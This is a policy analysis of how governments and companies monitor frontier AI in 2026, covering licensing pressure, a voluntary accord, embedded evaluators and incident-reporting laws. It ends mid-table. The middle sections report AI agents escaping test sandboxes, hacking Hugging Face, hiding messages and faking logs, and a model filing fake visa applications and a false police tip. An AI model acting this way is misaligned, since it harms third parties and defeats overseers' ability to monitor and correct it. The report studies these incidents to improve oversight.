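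The order carries no penalty for staying out, but Levi and colleagues expect that a company that declines may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources or becoming a trusted partner. After June, a company also has to consider that the government might pull its model from the market. For the leading developers, the decision to release a model no longer seems voluntary.

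The scheme still lacks most of what makes licensing useful. License applicants normally know the criteria and can appeal in some way, but here the criteria are secret, and the order states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

Pressure over releases also doesn't give the government information about models that companies keep to themselves. Export controls can restrict some internal use, as the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees showed, but officials have to know that a model exists before they can restrict it. The government could therefore control the launch of every well-known model through informal licensing while the monitor remained unaware of a more dangerous unreleased one.

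### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with his new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, did not sign.

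The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
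- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer is better than much of the law because it applies during training. If companies follow it, they will look for dangerous abilities months before they have to publish a transparency report. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

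But the reports go no further than the company's board. Suppose internal controls show that a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The second team confirms the result, the outside auditor finds that the controls worked well, and the board's committee hears about it. The company has then done everything the four layers require without telling the government.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A company that falsely claimed to have the controls might be sued for misleading its investors, but the suit would probably come long after a monitor needed the information.

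The signatories left open the possibility that laws or regulations might later include the same measures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei's description seems more accurate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to rely on faith in institutions to accept AI's high-stakes outputs. An auditor's report could provide some of the evidence, but only to people allowed to read it.

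### Evaluators inside the companies

Two companies soon gave outside evaluators more access than the accord required. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own staff. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, which is known for testing whether models deceive people; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

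An evaluator embedded in a company, with access like an employee's, could see which models its researchers are already using, read the raw results of earlier tests and ask an engineer why the team dropped one of those tests. A visiting tester who examines a model shortly before release sees only how it answers questions in that period. Embedding evaluators is a big improvement on this because most of the information a monitor needs exists only inside the company.

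The terms differ by company and evaluator. Anthropic cannot veto what METR's embedded staff publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Some redaction is necessary, because a full report on the pathogen test might teach someone how to make the pathogen. The report can still serve as a warning if the company can remove the method but must leave in the sentence saying that the model passed the test. OpenAI's terms look riskier on this point than Anthropic's, because the phrase "confidential information" is broad enough to cover that result too.

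A delay could be just as damaging. If an assessor finished a report on August 20 and agreed to wait 60 days, readers would learn of the danger on October 19. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor that hopes to keep its access has a reason to agree.

Limits on an assessor's scope are harder to notice from outside. An assessor brought in to study deception might never see the biology results, yet its report could be accurate about everything it covered. Four assessors with narrow assignments could leave the same gap. Each report should therefore state what the assessor asked to see but was not shown.

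None of these organizations is a public monitor. A right to publish is useful, but publishing is a clumsy way to raise an alarm about the result of a secret weapons test, and an evaluator might reasonably hesitate to do it. A better contract would let evaluators report such a result confidentially to a named agency on the same day, without asking the company first.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

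Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners. In the US, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps teams of examiners working at the largest national banks all year. The examiners get to know the banks' staff and see problems developing, much as METR's employees might at Anthropic. But the examiners also have legal powers under a federal statute, which lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

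The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is an even closer comparison. It stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and its rules require the owner to give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Anthropic has offered METR nearly the same access, but voluntarily.

International inspectors' access falls between voluntary and mandatory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under agreements that governments chose to sign but that are binding once in force.

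| Who is inside | What gives them access | Who learns the findings | What a refusal can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Agreement with the company | The public, after narrow redactions | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreements with the company, each with its own scope | The public, after redactions and possible delays | No legal penalty |
| Resident bank examiners | Federal statute | The regulator and the bank, in confidence | Fines, orders and, at worst, closure |
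| NRC resident inspectors | Federal statute and rules | The NRC, which publishes most reports | Fines or loss of the license |
| IAEA inspectors | Treaty and agreement with the country | The IAEA and its governing board | A report to the UN Security Council |

METR can publish its conclusions, an advantage over bank examiners, who generally can't tell the public what they found. If a bank regulator ignores its examiners, outsiders may not know until the bank fails. An embedded evaluator that can publish doesn't depend on one agency's willingness to act. The best arrangement for AI would combine an examiner's power to demand records with METR's freedom to publish.

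Legal powers don't guarantee a response either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had already found many of its weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's own review, published the next month, concluded that the supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them.

An inspected party can end access, as North Korea did when it expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002. The agency's board reported the country to the Security Council two months later, but the Council did not stop the program, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The expulsion did warn other governments, because they knew the inspectors had a right to be there. An AI company that ends a voluntary arrangement, however, can plausibly call this a routine business decision. A monitor could reduce the problem by announcing in advance that any loss of access will trigger an urgent review.

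### Can a duty to act rest on an agreement?

The best argument for agreements is that they are already in use, and CAISI was testing unreleased models under them when Congress had not yet passed a law on frontier AI. Officials can also rewrite an agreement when the technology changes, as they did in 2026 to allow classified testing. A statute written in 2024 might have required tests designed for that year's models.

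Companies may also be more candid under an agreement than under a legal duty. Some gave CAISI unreleased models with the safeguards removed, though no US law required it. A company that fears a penalty might send lawyers to every meeting and answer only the questions asked. Kolt and colleagues warned that a legal duty could also discourage testing. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work beside government evaluators and to provide computing power for their research, help that an unwilling company probably wouldn't offer.

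That candor depends on good relations, which the events of June may have damaged. A company that finds a minor jailbreak now has to consider whether telling the government will cost it weeks of sales. Anthropic responded by promising to share more, which is evidence against this concern, but it made the promise on the day the government lifted the controls.

Companies can also narrow an agreement without breaking it. Anthropic promised expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic will usually be the first to judge which models qualify, and a model used only by its own researchers may never be discussed. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports have already proved insufficient, and wants the government to see more of what happens inside companies and to have the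 power to investigate serious incidents.

Getting test results by agreement can also discourage a monitor from carrying out its duty to act on them. Suppose it has promised an emergency review whenever a model passes the pathogen test. If it calls a review, the company may share less about the next model. The monitor therefore has a reason to interpret a borderline result leniently, even if the company never threatens it. A bank examiner can be lenient too, but doesn't have to worry about losing access to the bank.

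Agreements are a good way to learn how to test models but a poor basis for a duty to respond. Congress could keep most of their benefits by requiring access in law and letting the parties negotiate details such as where the testing takes place and which staff help. Companies might resist this less than expected. Even as it complied with the June directive, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

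## Duties to report incidents, tested on the cases of 2026

Monitors receive most of their information on a schedule, such as in a quarterly summary or a report at release. A duty to report incidents covers the time between those reports by requiring the company to tell somebody within hours or days when something goes wrong.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a test model had filed 20 visa applications with the US State Department. California's duty to report incidents had been in force since January, but state officials said it did not cover the OpenAI case, and it almost certainly did not cover the Anthropic one.

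### The parts of an incident duty

Suppose an AI model breaks out of a company's test system on a Monday and copies files from a hospital. An engineer notices odd network traffic on Wednesday. On Friday the security team works out that the model caused it, and the following Tuesday the lawyers conclude that the company has to report the incident.

A 72-hour deadline could end on four different days depending on when it starts, so the starting point can matter more than the number of hours. It ends on Thursday if counted from the event, on Saturday if counted from the first sign, on Monday if counted from the security team's finding, and on Friday of the second week if counted from the lawyers' conclusion.

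How the law defines an incident matters even more. If it covers only incidents that injure someone, the company doesn't have to report the theft unless it injures a patient. The law also has to name a recipient who can act on the report, and it should require follow-up reports, because a company seldom understands an incident within three days.

### What counts in California

SB 53 requires reports of a "critical safety incident". In the text of the law that AGORA reproduces, the term covers four kinds of event:

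- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. The deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". It must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

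Under this definition, if a foreign government stole a model's weights, the company would have no incident to report until somebody was hurt, however dangerous the model. Only the deception clause can apply before any harm occurs. None of the four clauses covers a test showing that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, because that is a finding about the model and nothing has yet gone wrong.

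Every frontier developer has to report incidents, whatever its revenue. Under the reporting section, reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The report must give the date, why the event qualifies, a short description of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to, and the form doesn't require the cause or the remedy.

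SB 53 shortens the deadline to 24 hours if the incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", and the developer must then tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police. But this applies only to critical safety incidents. If thieves took a model's weights and announced an attack for the next day, the theft would not yet count as one because it had not injured anyone, so SB 53 would not require a report. A sensible company would report the theft anyway, but the law should not rely on companies choosing to do so.

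Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definition as California but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes. The state's new AI office will start receiving reports in January 2027.

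Accounts of the deal that produced the law differ on when the 72 hours begin. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), they begin once there is a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. But Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote a description in which they begin when the company has "made or reached the determination" that one has occurred. In the hospital example, a reasonable belief might exist on Friday and the determination might come four days later. The new office could settle this with a rule. It should choose reasonable belief, because otherwise a company could postpone its deadline by putting off its determination.

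The Illinois incident duty, also due in 2027, will have the same difficulty as California's with events that hurt nobody.

### Europe's graded deadlines

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

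- "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health";
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- "serious harm to property or the environment".

The EU's definition is much wider than California's because it includes indirect harm and sets no billion-dollar minimum for harm to property. It still requires some harm.

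The Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines that depend on the type of incident. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying out its own weights), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. Signatories must report even if they only suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that their model caused the harm.

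Companies are allowed more time to report a death than a hack. A hack can keep spreading while the company investigates, and establishing whether a chatbot contributed to somebody's death may take longer.

The Code also has the best rules on follow-up. A company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports cover the chain of events, the cause and the company's response. An official who received a confused first report in July would therefore get a clearer one in August without having to ask.

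### The securities rule

Public companies in the US have a separate duty to their investors to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, as Merken and Scarcella explain. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company itself makes that decision, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires it to do so without unreasonable delay.

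The rule defines an incident as an unauthorized occurrence "on or conducted through" the company's information systems that jeopardizes those systems or the information on them. The phrase "conducted through" might cover an AI agent that uses its developer's computers to attack someone else, but only if the attack also endangers the developer's own systems or data. The reports are meant for investors, so an event that is alarming for public safety could fall outside the rule because it would cost the company very little.

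| Rule | What counts | When the clock starts | Deadline | Who hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Injury, catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | Discovery of the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in emergencies, an appropriate authority |
| New York, from 2027 | Nearly the same | Reasonable belief or determination (accounts differ) | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
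| EU Code of Practice | Harm to people, infrastructure, rights or property; serious cybersecurity breaches | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| US securities rule | Cybersecurity incidents material to investors | The company's decision that the incident is material | 4 business days | The public |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

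During internal tests of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part.

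According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11 and spread over the next two days. Hugging Face stopped it and announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, though it did not know whose. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and on July 20 it connected its agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI then notified Hugging Face, and on July 21 it published its first account (OpenAI, 2026).

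OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. If every rule in the table had applied, with the reporting periods starting on July 20, the earliest deadline would have been New York's, on July 23. The four-business-day deadline would have fallen on July 24, the Code's five-day deadline on July 25, and California's on August 4.

OpenAI was slow to understand the incident. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On July 5 the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people in charge did not know about the message board. They fixed the faults they could see and resumed testing. The agents regained internet access on July 8, three days before the break-in.

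A duty to report even harmless escapes from a test environment would have covered what the team saw in May. With California's 15-day deadline, officials would have heard about it by mid-June, about four weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. They might not have understood the warning any better than OpenAI's managers did. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write up the incident for someone senior enough to sign the report, and the managers might then have noticed the message board.

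#### Whether California's law applied

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody has reported a death or injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the office was clearly right about three of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. The clause excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and the agents were supposed to stay inside it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower than that.

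There is also evidence of deception. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the incident with OpenAI's permission and found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. They published their findings on August 26, sixteen days after Snow told legislators that the law did not apply.

The deception clause probably should have applied. OpenAI could still argue that the deception did not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", because a break-in at a hosting company falls far short of 50 deaths. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it revealed no serious new risk. The office has not taken the view that the clause applied. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company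 reportable".

It's a bad sign that the clause's meaning is this uncertain in such a prominent case. The developer has to interpret the clause first, in private, and if it concludes that the clause does not apply, it sends officials no report that they could dispute.

California's vetoed SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly. It would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. These incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical controls. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face case. That seems right, provided the model was large enough. New York's legislature passed similar wording in 2025, but the state later adopted the narrower definition that California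 had enacted.

OpenAI fought SB 1047 but now wants SB 53 strengthened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A company that has already published an embarrassing report has a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same, but it can still be right about the law.

#### Whether the other rules applied

New York and Illinois had no duty in force in July. Their definitions would have raised the same question about deception.

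The EU's rules are more likely to cover the case. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting events like a cyberattack by a model, and OpenAI has signed it. OpenAI could argue that the duties did not cover the research model, because it was never on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol's agents copied private test data from Hugging Face, and the argument fails for that model if OpenAI was selling it in Europe. The Commission still could not have fined OpenAI for not reporting at the time, because its enforcement powers began on August 2.

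The SEC rule would matter only if OpenAI had to file reports with the commission and considered the incident material. State data breach laws cover exposed personal information, and would mostly have placed duties on Hugging Face, which held the data. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had informed law enforcement and other authorities about the incident, but it is unclear which authorities or when.

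Officials could also have learned of the incident from Hugging Face's announcement on July 16. A monitor that read it could have asked the handful of companies able to build such an agent to check their logs. OpenAI's alert came three days later. An inquiry might have shortened that delay, but no US agency was responsible for sending one.

### Anthropic's visa applications

A model that Anthropic was testing submitted one application for a non-immigrant visa in May and 19 more in August, through the public form on the State Department's website. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, told the State Department on October 8 and published a report the next day. The department processed none of the applications, and an official said the model had not hacked any of the department's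 systems.

The same disclosure included an incident from July, in which an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), authorities criticized the company for taking two months to report it.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and the State Department |
|---|---|---|
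| Event | July 11 to 13 | One application in May, 19 in August |
| Discovery | Alert on July 19; link to Hugging Face on July 20 | Late September |
| Notice to those affected | July 20 or 21 | October 8 |
| Publication | July 21; full report on August 26 | October 9 |

Anthropic took at least eight days after discovering the applications to tell the State Department. That would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline, but met California's 15-day deadline if the discovery came on or after September 23. More than four months passed between the first application and the notice, and for nearly all of that time Anthropic did not know there was anything to report.

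None of the rules seems to have required a report. The applications injured nobody and damaged no property. California's deception clause covers only deception "against the frontier developer", not deception of a government department. The EU Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches does not apply to filling in a public form that is open to anyone. The securities rule would have applied only if the applications had endangered Anthropic's own systems or data.

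The 20 forms were never processed and were only a nuisance, so a supporter of these laws could reply that a catastrophic-risk law shouldn't cover them. But the incident matters to a monitor because a model impersonated applicants to a government agency on its own initiative, and its developer failed to notice for months. The next such model might send something that officials act on.

### Incidents that companies find late

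Anthropic had already discovered other incidents long after they happened. The law firm Lowenstein notes that OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to real systems, affecting three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) announced the results on July 30 and encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

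The incidents took place between April and July, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). But the search missed a batch of records. Anthropic found these records in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident, which dated from January, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

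A reporting deadline counted from discovery would have started running seven months after that incident. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have brought the report less than two weeks sooner, whereas requiring monthly searches of test records could have brought it half a year sooner.

A discovery rule also gives companies an incentive not to look for incidents. A developer that monitors its agents closely finds more incidents and has to report them, while a careless one can truthfully say it discovered none. The law could remove the careless developer's advantage by requiring companies to keep complete logs, search them regularly and report any incident that a reasonable search would have found.

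Anthropic's search covered more than 140,000 runs in nine days, which makes it hard to argue that regular searches would be impractical.

### The White House demand

Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI set up in early October, responded to Anthropic's disclosure on October 9. It told all AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and to repair any harm. Its leaders said this process was "not optional" and called it a "critical national security obligation".

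The statement lacks most of what a duty to report incidents needs. It does not define an incident. "Immediately" presumably means after discovery, but the statement does not say so or set a deadline in hours. It requires companies to inform "the entities involved and the public" but does not specify where in government to send reports. As Curi and colleagues point out, it is also unclear how officials would enforce it.

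The leaders also cited no statute and mentioned only the voluntary accord from September. The task force has no statutory authority or budget, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The Commerce Department could have demanded answers through a survey under the Defense Production Act, but the statement did not invoke that power.

So the demand is mandatory mainly because companies fear the people making it. Given what happened to Fable 5 in June, that fear may be enough to persuade the largest developers. It won't help officials much with a company they have never heard of. A court also could not identify what a company had failed to do.

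The demand for immediate publicity could also cause harm. If a model has found an unknown flaw in widely used software, announcing the incident before the maker fixes the flaw would help attackers. A safer rule would require an immediate confidential report to the government and the victims, and a public account later. OpenAI followed roughly that order. In July it notified Hugging Face and published a first summary, then waited five weeks to release the technical details.

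#### The promised early-warning system

The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period to settle how the government should deal with the technology. That period ends on February 12, 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research, will build a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

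The list is promising because breaches and jailbreaks count even if no one is hurt. But the members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, so the system may well depend on companies' cooperation.

Its place in government is also a little strange. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which doesn't include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps companies deal with hacks (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A reporting system built by the Pentagon should be good at protecting secrets, but it may be less good at warning a hosting company or a city police department that an AI model has been using its website.

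The administration had announced no finished system by early December. In a December 3 opinion piece, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, Wasinger and Yang (2026) still listed incident reporting among the subjects that the task force's recommendations were reportedly due to cover.

### The bill in the House

Congress had a more complete proposal before either case became public. On June 25, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. It would require developers of frontier models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the secretary of commerce within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover and set the reporting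 thresholds after consulting developers and other experts.

This bill would be much more useful to a monitor than any of the state laws because it covers "dangerous capabilities". If a company found on August 20 that its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it would have to tell the Commerce Department by August 27. Under California's schedule for internal-use summaries, officials might wait until November and still not see the result.

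In August, OpenAI said that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached a critical threshold in the company's safety rules because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused some internal work on the model. OpenAI made the announcement voluntarily, but Moran's bill would have required it to report to the government unless the department had set a higher reporting threshold.

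The bill would also require the Commerce Department to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours. Telling Congress is a modest response to a dangerous model, but it would be mandatory, whereas under SB 53 California's office must review a report and may pass it on.

The bill leaves too much to the department's discretion. A secretary who disliked the law could set the thresholds so high that no model met them. Congress could prevent this by writing a short list of reportable events into the statute and letting the department add to it.

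The bill has not become law. Merken and Scarcella found in mid-September that a company may have no clear duty to publicly disclose alarming behavior it discovers in a test if there is no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers.

### Near misses

Every definition now in force leaves out most near misses, events that could have done serious harm but didn't. Aviation shows why they are worth collecting. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misread an instruction and narrowly missed a ridge in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

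The US government's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others since 1976. Its staff remove the names and circulate the lessons. Sharing reports can help AI developers too. In 2026, Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI had published some. Some of Anthropic's incidents, including one in January, happened before OpenAI's agents began misbehaving in May. If Anthropic had known about the January incident and shared it in February, OpenAI might have watched its test environments more closely.

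#### Too many reports

A broad duty can overwhelm officials with reports. US banks must report suspicious transactions, and because they risk penalties for missing one, they often report any transaction that might look bad later. Financial firms filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators can read closely.

For AI, the risk of too many reports depends on how the duty defines an incident. Models under test look for shortcuts all the time, so a duty to report each attempt would produce a flood of trivial reports. Unauthorized access to another party's system is much rarer. Anthropic's first search found six cases in 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, and those six cases made up three incidents. Even if every frontier developer had several times that many, a small office could read all the reports.

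A sensible rule would therefore require a prompt report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to a real system, escapes the environment meant to contain it, or deceives people outside the company without being asked to. This rule would have covered the message board incident in May, the Hugging Face incident in July and the visa applications. Companies could report the attempts that their safeguards stopped as monthly totals, which would show a sudden rise without requiring a write-up of each attempt.

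Reporting duties need only a narrow exception for tests. If a company builds a fake bank to see whether a model will rob it, robbing the fake bank isn't an incident, but leaving the test and robbing a real bank is. The wording of California's law could support this distinction, but state officials have not read it that way.

#### Fear of blame

The other worry is that companies will report less if reports lead to punishment, and events since July give them some reason to expect that. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the OpenAI hack. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their test environments. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, so a company that reported an incident to that task force would also be informing the head of the FTC.

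METR's inclusion is particularly unfortunate because an outside evaluator that is investigated after examining an incident may hesitate to examine the next one, whatever the merits of the case.

Anthropic has a further reason to be wary of reporting incidents. In October it warned investors that government bodies might target it with investigations, licensing restrictions or action against its employees' visas (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). It tied this risk to its policy positions, and companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, but a company with that worry will be reluctant to send officials a list of its mistakes.

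Yet companies have so far disclosed more after each controversy. Anthropic published nine days after OpenAI, Meta disclosed similar breakouts at about the same time, and Anthropic made another disclosure in October. Public pressure probably explains part of this, along with the fear that a victim or journalist would reveal the incident first. According to Mission Local, Reuters did that in September, when it connected OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May involving a German website. But outsiders see only the incidents that companies disclose or fail to hide, so they cannot know how many others companies kept quiet.

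Aviation regulators dealt with blame by having one agency collect reports and another enforce the rules. Pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration, the enforcer, with reports of their own mistakes, so NASA, which cannot punish them, runs the reporting system. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

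AI developers should not get all of that protection. A pilot risks their own life by flying badly, whereas a company can profit from skipping precautions and then report the consequences to escape a fine. Kolt and colleagues' idea of shielding honest reporters works best when a company reports a near miss on time and then fixes the cause. Anyone the company has harmed should still be able to sue, and a company that conceals an incident should face a much heavier penalty than one that reports it.

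## Models used only inside the company and AI that does AI research

Most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Such a model is not subject to duties that depend on a release, including the three states' transparency reports, most EU duties and the government's 30-day review under the June 2026 executive order.

Suppose a developer finishes model A in January and uses it to write the training code for model B. Model B is ready in May and is used to design most of the experiments behind model C, which goes on sale in October. The company publishes one transparency report, about C. If A had a hidden flaw that passed to B during training and then to C, the first report officials read would be about the third model with that flaw. California's confidential summaries of internal risk might mention A or B, but only if the company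 had written an assessment of them.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 28, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that does AI research or don't specify which figures companies must report. The 22 researchers who wrote it include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in 2021 imagined government monitors with no more access than an ordinary customer.

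Models used only inside a company may be far more powerful than its public ones. Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that this was the case at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to Axios, many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

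Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would exempt the most capable models from every duty that begins at release, though it might be the cautious choice. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This is especially true of a model that does research, because it may be able to change the company's code and its next model, which no customer can do.

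### How AI research could speed itself up

AI systems that do research can make their successors more capable or reduce the computing power they need, so that the company can do more AI research with them on the same chips. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers and take as much computing power to run as today's systems, one frontier developer could run enough of them on its chips to do the work of at least millions of top human researchers.

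Good ideas become harder to find, so a larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress. Researchers measure the balance between these two effects with the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

If r is 1.5, doubling the total effort makes the software about 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about 70% of the time the previous one took. If r is 0.5, the workforce becomes only 1.4 times as large, and the next doubling takes about 40% longer than the previous one. Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

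Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. A quarterly report would then cover two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

The estimates rest on limited data, and both chip supply and training time could slow progress. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and if bigger models need proportionally bigger experiments, the available data suggest that software improvements alone would not cause an explosion. Large training runs can also take three months or more, however fast the researchers think. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes a similar disagreement. Some observers expect rapid acceleration and weaker human control,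 while others see AI research assistants as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Companies hold much of the information that could settle this. A better estimate of r requires knowing how a company divides its research spending among staff, chips for experiments and chips that run AI systems doing research. Reports would therefore be useful to skeptics too, because they might show that the process is stalling.

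### What companies could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* defines 14 measures of how far AI has automated research and how this affects progress and human oversight. Six look most useful to a monitor.

| Measure | What the company records | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
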